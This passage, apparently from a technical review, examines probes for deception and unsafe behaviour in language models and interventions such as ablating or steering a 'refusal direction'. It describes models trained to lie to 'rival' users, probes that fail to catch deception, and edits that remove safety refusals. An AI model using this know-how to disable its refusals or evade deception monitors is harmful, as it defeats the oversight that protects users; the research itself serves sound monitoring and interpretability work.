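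A confound of this kind can go undetected no matter how much a probe is tested on data like its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. On ally trials, the true bit is always the same as the answer the game prescribes, so a probe trained on these trials could be tracking either, and more ally trials could not show which.

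On rival trials the two labels are always opposite. Swapping the positive and negative labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so for a probe fitted to ally trials

AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B on this game until it answered every rival falsely. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted to ally trials scored an average of 0.006 on rival trials. The same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer, and a probe fitted to both kinds of trial recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

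The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying would not have. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have been detecting a copy of it. Simple copying is less likely in a variant where the model had to compute the bit by comparing two numbers. There, a probe on a Gemma model instructed to deceive stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers. Probes fitted to ally trials did not always fail on rival trials, as they scored 0.815 and 0.969 in two other trained models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit.

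### When the data change

A probe can also be accurate on one kind of deception and fail on another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes on ten datasets, including lies told under pressure, concealed abilities and invented information. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. They also tested a standard probe trained on simple facts, each preceded by an instruction to act as an honest or a deceptive person. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 across the ten datasets and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984.

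They fitted 2,000 such probes to activations from Gemma 2 9B, varying four choices to see which mattered most. The pair of honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

Natarajan and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The result is equally consistent with the probes detecting the instruction. When Jayabahu fed models replies that could not be lies because they stated no value for the secret bit, probes could still identify which instruction had come before.

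Better instructions helped, but it is less clear by how much. One pair of instructions, chosen on samples set aside from three of the datasets, raised the average AUROC by 0.032, to 0.721. Natarajan and colleagues also wrote pairs aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Picking the best of these for each dataset raised the average by 0.108, to 0.797. The largest gain was on a dataset of lies told under pressure about known facts, where AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, but detection there was still weak.

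The larger average gain comes from choosing each probe by its score on the same data used to report it, and the best of many scores is usually partly luck. If 16 useless probes with unrelated errors each scored 50 honest and 50 deceptive replies, their AUROCs would scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the best would average about 0.60. Natarajan and colleagues therefore present the 0.108 as a ceiling. They also picked the best of 16 probes on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, where it came first again 45% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. On artificial data with a known type of deception, the probe aimed at that type beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. Some of the gain therefore looks real, provided the developer knows which kind of deception to expect.

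Researchers who compare prompts, models or stages of training must also choose whether to refit the probe each time. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Truth probes refitted for each wording scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe, fitted once and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986 on the same trials, though both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. The difference came from the probes, so a low score from a refitted probe does not show that the wording made the model hide the truth. But an unchanged probe can also do worse. One that had learned to read a stated bit fell to 0.282 when the model had to work out the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

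### The wrong target or the wrong comparison

A probe may predict its target well on new data even though that target is not what its user needs. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with one exchange, in which a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model declines. A probe for harmful requests gives the prompt a score of 0.998, while a probe for unsafe replies gives it 0.069. Both are right, because the request is harmful and the reply is safe. Using the first probe to predict unsafe behaviour would therefore raise a false alarm.

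The study covered four families of chat models in five settings: prompts framed as tests, jailbreaks, changes of persona, pressure to agree with the user, and requests that mix languages. It measured the probe's advantage as

advantage = AUROC of the probe − AUROC of the comparator

with both scored on the same examples against the same labels. Averaged over 60 combinations of model, setting and random seed, the advantage was only 0.027, but the averages for single settings ranged from +0.385 to −0.241.

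The +0.385 came from the setting that framed prompts as tests, where the probe was compared with a regular expression that looked for 16 stock refusal phrases. In the chat models this detector scored between 0.31 and 0.49, so reversing its verdicts would have improved it, and beating it shows little. Li and colleagues then compared the probe with a pool of three safety judges (language models trained to flag unsafe text), using the highest of the three judges' scores for each example. The probe scored 0.98 and the pool 0.90 at detecting harmful requests, while at predicting unsafe replies the probe scored 0.83 and the pool 0.84. Compared with the best single judge for each task, the probe scored 0.018 higher on requests and 0.010 lower on replies.

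These last figures are rough. The researchers chose the best judge and the best of three types of probe by their scores on the test data, and they do not claim that the small differences show the methods are equal. Simple mistakes can also distort the comparison. When the researchers first tried a larger judge on Qwen3-8B, they read its scores the wrong way round, which made its AUROC appear to be 0.150 and the probe's advantage 0.818. After they corrected the error, the judge's AUROC was 0.938 and the probe's advantage was 0.030.

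In the persona setting, the probes outperformed the original comparator by an average of 0.204. Li and colleagues also predicted the same labels from the length of the reply, and length did better than the probe on three of the four models. On Llama, length reached an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe. Length also did better on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, while the probe was ahead on Mistral-7B, by 0.665 to 0.640. These results do not prove that the probes relied on length.

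The labels were doubtful in the setting that pressured the model to agree. Three judges labelled the same 200 replies, and their average agreement was 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of them agreed well with each other (0.80) but not with the third (0.24 and 0.28). A probe's accuracy isn't meaningful until someone decides which labels are right, and even two judges that agree may share mistakes.

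Li and colleagues also found faults in their test-framing data. Item numbers in the prompts were correlated with the labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and test data. In a later study, they gave every prompt the same number and kept all copies of a request on the same side of each train-test split. They also trained new probes to predict the safety of the reply directly from activations at the last token of the prompt, at a layer fixed in advance. On Llama, the new probe predicted unsafe replies with an AUROC of 0.983 (95% interval 0.967 to 0.995). On the other three models, the AUROC ranged from 0.889 to 0.938.

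A probe that only recognised harmful requests could still score well above chance at predicting unsafe replies. Llama gave 49 unsafe replies to 1,000 prompts, of which 500 were harmful requests. If all 49 followed harmful requests, a perfect detector of harmful requests would score those 49 prompts above the 500 harmless ones and equal to the other 451 harmful ones. Its AUROC for unsafe replies would be (500 + 451/2) / 951, or about 0.76. The AUROC among harmful requests only is therefore stronger evidence, because recognising harm does not help there. It was 0.973 on Llama and between 0.810 and 0.898 on the other models, so the probes did predict something about the reply, at least as the judges rated it, before the model wrote it.

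It is unknown whether they would do so elsewhere. Li and colleagues tested probes for harmful requests on 800 prompts from another source. The probes scored 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a classifier based on word counts. The team could not run the same test on the probes for unsafe behaviour because they had no independent labels for replies. Deliberate perturbation also reversed the original probes' rankings in all ten cases tested.

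### What a predictive claim should report

Li and colleagues set cut-offs for several of these checks before their main runs. A probe's AUROC should fall by less than 15 points when someone rewords the prompts, reach at least 0.75 on harm categories left out of the training data, and stay within 5 points of 0.5 when the labels are random. They describe the cut-offs as practical choices, and other values would be just as defensible. Their original probes fully passed five of the eight predictive checks. Whatever the cut-offs, anyone who claims a readout predicts something should report at least the following.

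- The exact target and where its labels came from. If several people or models supplied them, the report should include how often they agreed.
- How the researcher separated training from test data, and whether the same requests or templates occur in both.
- The score with an interval and the number of positive cases. Llama's 0.983, for example, rests on 49 unsafe replies.
- Every choice that depended on seeing scores, including the layer, the type of probe, the prompt and the comparator, with the number of options tried and the data used to choose.
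- The scores of simple alternatives, such as reply length or a text classifier, and of the strongest available judge, on the same examples and labels.
- The score on cases where the target and its likeliest confound disagree, such as correct answers that break an instruction.
- The score of the unchanged probe on data from another source. If the claim compares models or prompts, refitted probes belong beside it.
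- For a claim that the model learned the property in training, the scores of the same procedure on copies with random weights. If the probe is large enough to memorise its labels, the control-task gap as well.

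## How do we test whether the model uses what a probe reads?

A probe can pass every check on its predictions and still read something the model doesn't use, like h₂ in the small model. Much early work on probes overlooked this. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes the strong form of the assumption behind that work, which is that a model represents a property if and only if probes can consistently predict it. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses the property.

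### Removing, adding and swapping

The simplest edit is to ablate one direction. If the direction v has length 1, the formula reduces to

h − (v·h)v

The researcher chooses which layers and token positions to edit, runs the model on prompts that normally produce the behaviour, and counts how often it still occurs. If the behaviour disappears, this is evidence that the direction was necessary for it under the conditions tested.

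After one direction is removed, another probe may still recover the concept from what is left. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeats the removal. A researcher fits a linear classifier for the concept, removes the directions it relies on from every activation, and fits a new classifier to what remains. The process stops when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. By then, it may have removed hundreds of directions, along with any other information they carried.

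Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) needs only one step. It makes the smallest average squared change to the activations that leaves linear classifiers no better than a constant guess. For a concept with two values, let δ be the difference between the class means, μ the mean of all activations and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The general formula in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) then comes down to

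h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

which makes the two class means equal. In the invented refusal example, ablation moved the activation (2.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 1.4). If the two groups are the same size and scatter equally in all directions, LEACE moves it to (1.7, 0.9), which scores 2.5, the midpoint between the groups. When the true label of each input is available, *LEACE* (2023) gives a still smaller edit that shifts each class as a block until its mean reaches the overall mean. A nonlinear probe may still recover the concept after any of these edits. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out, equal means do not even guarantee that every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5.

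Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv to test whether adding the direction v is enough to produce a behaviour. The researcher runs prompts that normally do not produce the behaviour and tries several values of α, including negative ones. If the behaviour becomes more common as α rises and less common as it falls, that is better evidence of sufficiency than a result from a single value of α.

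Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. In the model that outputs the sign of h₁ + h₃, where h₃ is normally zero, a large h₃ is sufficient for a yes but not necessary, since ablating it changes nothing. If a model refuses only when a text is both harmful and phrased as a request, each signal is necessary but not sufficient. Removing either signal stops the refusal, but adding only one to a prompt that lacks both does not cause a refusal.

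Patching can test either claim. It works best with two prompts that differ only in the property of interest, such as x, "The keys on the table", and x′, "The key on the table". The researcher copies h from the run on x into the run on x′. To swap only the part along a direction v, one uses

h(x′) − (v·h(x′))v + (v·h(x))v

The result is often reported as a normalised indirect effect, a quantity from causal mediation analysis. Let m be a measure of the output, such as the model's raw score for "are" minus its raw score for "is". Then

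normalised indirect effect = (m(x′ with h from x) − m(x′)) / (m(x) − m(x′))

The denominator is the total effect of changing the prompt, and the numerator is the part that patching this one activation reproduces. If m is 4 for x, −4 for x′ and 2 for the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. The ratio is 1 if the patch reproduces the whole difference and 0 if it reproduces none of it. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible, and the ratio becomes unstable when the two prompts give similar values of m.

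This version tests sufficiency. To test necessity, we put the activation from x′ into the run on x and measure how much of the difference is lost. If m falls only from 4 to 3, the loss is 1/8. The two results are compatible, because other parts of the model may also carry the information. For the same reason, the effects of several components need not add up to 1.

### What to put in place of the removed value

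Ablation replaces a score with another value, and the choice of value can change the result. Suppose the score v·h is 12 for every harmful request and 8 for every harmless one, both kinds are equally common, and the model refuses whenever the score is above 9. Setting the score to zero stops all refusals. Setting it to its mean, 10, makes the model refuse everything. Resampling, which takes the score from a randomly chosen request, makes the model refuse half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones.

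All three edits destroy the information about harm. But a test using only harmful requests would find that refusals fell from 100% to 0%, stayed at 100%, or fell to 50%, depending on the edit. Testing harmless requests as well shows that the model treats the two kinds alike after every edit. Zero is also far from any score this model normally computes, and setting a score to such an unusual value can have effects unrelated to the lost information.

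### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) most clearly separated a probe's accuracy from the model's use of what the probe reads. The researchers studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They used INLP to erase six properties, one at a time, from BERT's final-layer activations, then passed the edited activations to the part of BERT that predicts the word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Without any edit, BERT predicted the word correctly 94% of the time, since the word was visible in the input.

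| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
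| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but erasing them did not hurt word prediction. Erasing the coarse part of speech lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by about 4. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was only 0.085. Six cases are too few to rule out a real correlation, but the phrase boundary result alone shows that a good probe score does not guarantee that the model uses the property.

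The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. To check whether the missing property accounted for the loss, Elazar and colleagues supplied the true labels as an extra input and retrained the later layers. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which shows that erasing grammatical relations had removed other information too. Retraining with the labels added 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been erased, so these figures slightly overstate the recovery.

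The finding about phrase boundaries is also limited, because Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in an earlier layer, before the edit. They also repeated the experiment with the words hidden, as they are during BERT's training. Erasing phrase starts then lowered performance by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for erasing random directions. Erasing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4.

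### The Othello board

In two well-known cases, probes found something that the model also used. One involves Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over their opponent's discs by trapping them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million sequences of random legal moves. The training data didn't include the board, but the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

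Nonlinear probes could predict whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% in an untrained copy of the network. Linear probes never got below 20%. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers edited the activation step by step until the probe read one square differently, for example black instead of white. If the edited board allowed N legal moves, they took the model's N most likely moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model could not have been recalling games from its training data.

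This test is demanding because it predicts a particular set of moves, which an edit that merely disrupted the model would be very unlikely to produce. However, a nonlinear probe can perform some of the computation itself, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the model, had computed the board state.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy for these labels, compared with 75.0% for black and white. Colour is harder to read because it depends on both whether the disc belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player has, and a linear probe cannot combine the two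 in the way required. Adding the probe's direction at every layer reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

Later work extended these results to other versions of the model. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes succeed even in a one-layer model. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the board representation grows stronger with depth.

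But the board does not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found that the legal moves could be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may often be enough to find one. Editing the board still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors on average. The model therefore seems to have more than one way to find a legal move, and successful edits do not show that it used the board for every prediction.

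### The refusal direction

The other case is refusal, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, using 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. This gave one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position after the instruction. Using a separate validation set with 32 instructions of each kind, they chose the candidate whose ablation most reduced refusal. To qualify, a candidate had to cause refusal when added and barely change the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions when ablated. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where an edit might simply block the words that begin a refusal.

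The main tests used new prompts, 100 harmful and 100 harmless. Ablating the direction at every layer and position greatly reduced refusals of the harmful prompts. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse many of the harmless ones. One model, for example, refused a request for the health benefits of yoga. The researchers describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal.

They also tested whether the edit damaged the models in other ways. In the largest model of each of the five families, the equivalent edit to the weights changed scores by −1.4 to +0.1 points on a broad knowledge test and by −0.7 to +1.5 points on school mathematics. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where refusal may itself affect the answers.

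Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and warned that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Later studies support the warning. Zhao and colleagues, as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it, and used interventions to separate their effects. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the refusal direction is not unique. Every model it tested had regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controlled refusal.

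*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* shows that a direction can be sufficient to cause refusal but seldom necessary for it. The researchers computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of requests that treat the model as human. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical). On a test set where Gemma-2-9B normally refused half the harmful prompts and half the harmless ones, steering with any one of the directions raised both rates to at least 92%. But ablating any one of them reversed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all the kinds reversed 81%.

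So each direction was nearly sufficient for refusal, but none was necessary for most refusals. The low ablation figures need some caution. Ablating the direction closest to the one in the 2024 study reversed only 1.8% of refusals on Gemma, yet the same researchers report that it removed most safety-related refusals.

### The controls a causal claim needs

When an edit changes a model's behaviour, any disturbance of the same size might have done the same, so researchers repeat the edit with random directions. For steering, they use random vectors of the same length. For ablation, removing the same number of random directions is a weak test, because a random direction holds on average only 1/d of the squared length of an activation with d entries (1/4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B), and removing so little will rarely change anything. A stricter control removes an equally large part of the activation,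 or a direction that reads some other property equally well.

The edit may also have broken the model's output. A model that produces nonsense no longer refuses, so a detector that looks for refusal phrases will count the edit as a success. Arditi and colleagues therefore also used a safety classifier to check whether the replies contained harmful content. They considered all their coherence measures flawed, which is a reason to use more than one and to read a sample of the replies.

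If performance on unrelated tasks falls as much as the target behaviour, the edit has probably removed something general. If researchers choose the direction, layer and strength of an edit by its effects on certain prompts, testing on those same prompts will overstate the effect. Arditi and colleagues used separate prompts for fitting, selection and testing. This separation is especially important because they chose among many candidate directions by causal effect, and the direction that best controls a behaviour may differ from the one that best detects it.

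### Checking that the edit did what it was meant to do

These controls still do not show whether an edit changed the property fully, or changed only that property. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both with validation probes, which they fitted on different data from the probes that guided the edits. Completeness is how close the validation probe's output comes to the intended result. If P is the output after the edit and P* the intended one, then

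completeness = 1 − D(P, P*)

where D is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For an edit meant to turn singular into plural, P* gives plural a probability of 1. If the probe gives it 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For an edit meant to erase number, P* gives each value 0.5, and the distance is doubled so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. A probe that gives 0.7 and 0.3 after such an edit is at a distance of 0.2, so completeness is 0.6.

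Selectivity measures how little the edit changes a property that it should leave alone:

selectivity = 1 − D(Q after, Q before) / M

where Q is a validation probe's output for the other property and M is the largest distance possible from its starting value. If Q moves from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, the distance is 0.3 and M is 0.8, so selectivity is 0.625.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

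reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

The harmonic mean of a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.4 is 0.72/1.3, or 0.55, whereas the ordinary average is 0.65. The harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower score, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero, even though it is perfectly selective.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". They aimed to alter how the model represents the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", while preserving that of "keys". At the final layer, INLP, which erases the target property, scored 0.33 for completeness, 0.78 for selectivity and 0.46 for reliability. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but pushes the activation to the opposite value, scored 1.00, 0.72 and 0.83. A nonlinear method that follows the gradient of a probe scored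 0.89, 0.40 and 0.55, close to the worked example. No method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear edits did best in the first nine layers and AlterRep in the last three.

Canby and colleagues think erasure scored badly because no real sentence corresponds to an erased activation. Swapping "boy" for "boys" changes the grammatical number, but every English noun in that position is either singular or plural. The validation probes were never fitted to erased activations, so their outputs on them may mean little. If so, the low scores are partly due to the probes rather than the edits. The same doubt applies to amnesic probing, which relies on erasure.

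*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that edits activations without a probe to guide it. The method calculates which change to the activation would most increase the model's score for one word, such as "are", relative to another, such as "is", and makes that change in small steps while the model runs. On sentences like those above, it had a reliability of 0.87 on Llama-3-8B and 0.89 on Pythia-70M, compared with 0.77 and 0.49 for AlterRep. On one set of sentences with a different grammatical pattern, however, it scored 0.63 on Llama, while a gradient method guided by a probe scored 0.96.

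The method is better suited to controlling a model than to testing what it uses. At the final layer, the edit adds the difference between the two words' output vectors, so the score for "are" must rise relative to "is", whether or not the model uses grammatical number to choose its verbs. The experiments also show that an edit aimed at the verb makes a separate probe classify the subject as plural and mostly leaves the other property unchanged.

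### When steering does nothing

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found that what could be read from Gemma 3 4B did not match what the model used. They studied the realisation effect, in which people take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one. They computed a direction at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was open or settled. The settled version scored higher on this direction in 91% of 756 new pairs and in 81% of 324 pairs that asked for a decision about risk.

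They then steered the model along this direction on the 648 decision prompts, which asked for a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Positive doses pointed towards "settled" and negative ones towards "open".

| Dose | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
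| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero at every dose, and the mean wager rose in whichever direction the researchers steered. Natural variation in the probe's reading did not predict the decisions either. Within matched pairs, its correlation was 0.07 with the change in wager and 0.001 with the change in risk level.

Walsh and Barkett conclude that the direction may track whether an outcome is settled without affecting the choice of a number. That may be right, but an edit can fail for other reasons, several of which their study does not rule out.

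The dose may be too small. On the decision prompts, the open and settled versions differed by an average of 137 along the direction. If that figure is on the same scale as the steering, a dose of 50 is about a third of the natural difference and 150 is slightly more than all of it. A dose too weak to matter would leave only noise, which need not reverse when the steering does. This weakens the researchers' argument that even a weak dose would have had opposite effects in opposite directions. The risk level fell very slightly from the negative dose to the largest positive one, but without confidence intervals we can't tell whether this was chance.

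A positive control helps here by checking whether the same edit changes an answer that depends directly on the property. When the model had to label each scenario as open or settled, a dose of +100 raised the share labelled settled only from 14% to 20%, and −100 lowered it to 12%. This check used a slightly different direction, and some prompts contained the instruction twice. Still, if steering barely changes the answer to a direct question about the property, its failure to change a wager is weak evidence that the model does not use the property.

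Floor effects can also hide a result. One of the small models described earlier refused only 6% of harmful requests, so no ablation could have lowered its refusal rate by more than 6 points. Answers in the wrong format cause a related problem because they drop out of the comparison. At a dose of −50, 106 of 216 replies to one group of Walsh and Barkett's prompts did not contain exactly two whole numbers.

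An ablation may also have no effect because the model has a backup. If either of two directions is enough to cause a refusal, the model still refuses when only one is ablated, so researchers must ablate both to see that it uses them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites work that found backup refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc in an Othello model's representation of the board at one layer, the next layer could restore it from information they had not edited, so they repeated the edit at every later layer. Walsh and Barkett edited only the last token at one layer, which left the description of the outcome intact at all earlier positions.

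Finally, the edit may be at the wrong layer, either after the model has used the information, as may have happened with BERT's phrase boundaries, or before the model has computed it. Repeating the edit across layers and positions can reveal this, and a probe at a later layer can show whether the edit persists. If an edit is large enough, passes its positive control and persists, but the behaviour does not change, the model probably does not use that direction for that behaviour. The report still needs an interval around the effect, because a test that finds no reliable change may have missed one large enough to matter.

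## Why can the best direction for detection be a poor one for control?

Researchers often reuse a probe's direction for steering. This can fail even when the model relies on the property, because detection requires a direction that separates the classes despite everything else that varies in the activations, while steering requires one that changes what later layers compute when the activations are shifted along it.

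### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers ran into this problem before interpretability researchers did. They train classifiers on recordings from many electrodes or brain regions, but the channels with the largest weights are not necessarily involved in the task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, and warned that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

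A linear classifier computes a score w·x from the measurements x. Haufe and colleagues call w a filter, because it has to amplify the signal and suppress the noise at the same time. The pattern, a, shows how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. For a single score, it is

a = Σw / Var(w·x)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of x. Each entry of a gives the average rise in that measurement when the score rises by 1.

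A small example shows how far apart the two can be. A signal s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, n is noise from a standard normal distribution, and an activation has two entries:

x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n

The filter (1, −1) recovers s exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. Its two weights are equal in size, although x₂ contains no signal and the filter uses it only to subtract the noise. The variances of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1, so Σw = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). The score has a variance of 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in x₁ alone.

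The difference between the class means points in the same direction. The average activation is (1, 0) when s is +1 and (−1, 0) when s is −1, so the difference is (2, 0). A score along this direction ignores x₂ and keeps all the noise in x₁, so it classifies only 84% of cases correctly.

A classifier can even give the most weight to a channel that, by itself, barely correlates with the label. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means differ only in the first of two channels, yet the best possible classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight. The second channel's correlation with the label is 0.04, compared with 0.83 for the first channel and 0.92 for the classifier that combines them.

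Language models show the same gap. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the weights and patterns of 150 probes. The patterns were nearly identical to the difference of class means, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99, but the weights had a median similarity to the patterns of only 0.30 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights were also less stable when each probe was fitted to five different subsets of the questions. The least similar pair of weight vectors had a median similarity of 0.82 on Llama and 0.84 on Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

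### What a push changes

Neither vector shows which push will change the output most. Suppose the later layers depend on the activation x only through r·x. Adding a unit vector v to x changes r·x by r·v, which is largest when v points along r. But r comes from the weights of the later layers, and the activations and labels used to fit a probe do not determine it.

The table compares three directions in the example, each scaled to length 1. The middle one is a compromise between the other two.

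| Direction | Accuracy as a detector | Change in x₁ | Change in x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), difference of means | 84% | 1 | 1 |
| (2, −1), compromise | 98% | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| (1, −1), filter | 100% | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The best steering direction depends on what later layers use. It is the difference of means if they use x₁, the filter if they use x₁ − x₂, and the compromise if they use 2x₁ − x₂. So neither the best detector nor the difference of means is guaranteed to steer best.

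The difference of means can be the better direction for control because it can have fewer side effects, even if the model uses the cleaner signal x₁ − x₂, as we might expect a well-trained model to do. Suppose s is −1 and we want to raise x₁ − x₂ from −1 to 1. Adding (2, 0) produces (1 + n, n), exactly the activation that s = +1 would have given with the same noise. Adding (1, −1) also works and is a shorter push, but it produces (n, n − 1), which is what s = +1 would have given with the noise lowered by 1. The noise is irrelevant only for detecting s. In a real model, it might be the text's topic or language, which other parts of the model may use.

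### Logistic regression against the difference of means

Logistic regression learns something close to a filter, and in early experiments on truthfulness, the difference of class means worked better for steering. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trace this finding to inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method uses the accuracy of logistic-regression probes to choose which attention heads (units within an attention block) to edit, but the difference of means worked much better for the edit than the probes' own directions. In 2024, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also found that the difference of means had the larger causal effect, measured by the normalised indirect effect. Logistic regression was the better classifier on Llama-2-7B, but the two were about equal on larger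 models.

Bajwa and Poesio tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three targets: deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim). To measure steering, they showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, steered the activations of the transcript's tokens, and asked whether the behaviour was present. They reported the result as a normalised indirect effect, where 1 is the full gap between transcripts with and without the behaviour.

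For high stakes, logistic regression was better for detection and the difference of means was better for steering, as expected. On conversations from another source, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.737 for the difference of means. At the strongest dose, steering with the difference of means had an effect of 1.34, compared with 0.32 for logistic regression. The ordering was the same for deception, though the effects were tiny on one set of new scenarios. In those scenarios, going from the most negative dose to the most positive raised the effect from −0.064 to 0.046 for the difference of means and lowered it from 0.087 to −0.087 for logistic regression.

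The ordering was reversed for sycophancy. The best detector was a difference of means at the last token, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the best steering direction came from a version of logistic regression that learns which tokens to weight. Ordinary logistic regression, averaged over tokens, still steered worst. The replies in this dataset share a template and differ mainly in the final word, so averaging over tokens dilutes the difference. Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with the last-token difference of means, so the reversal may come from the choice of tokens rather than the choice of method.

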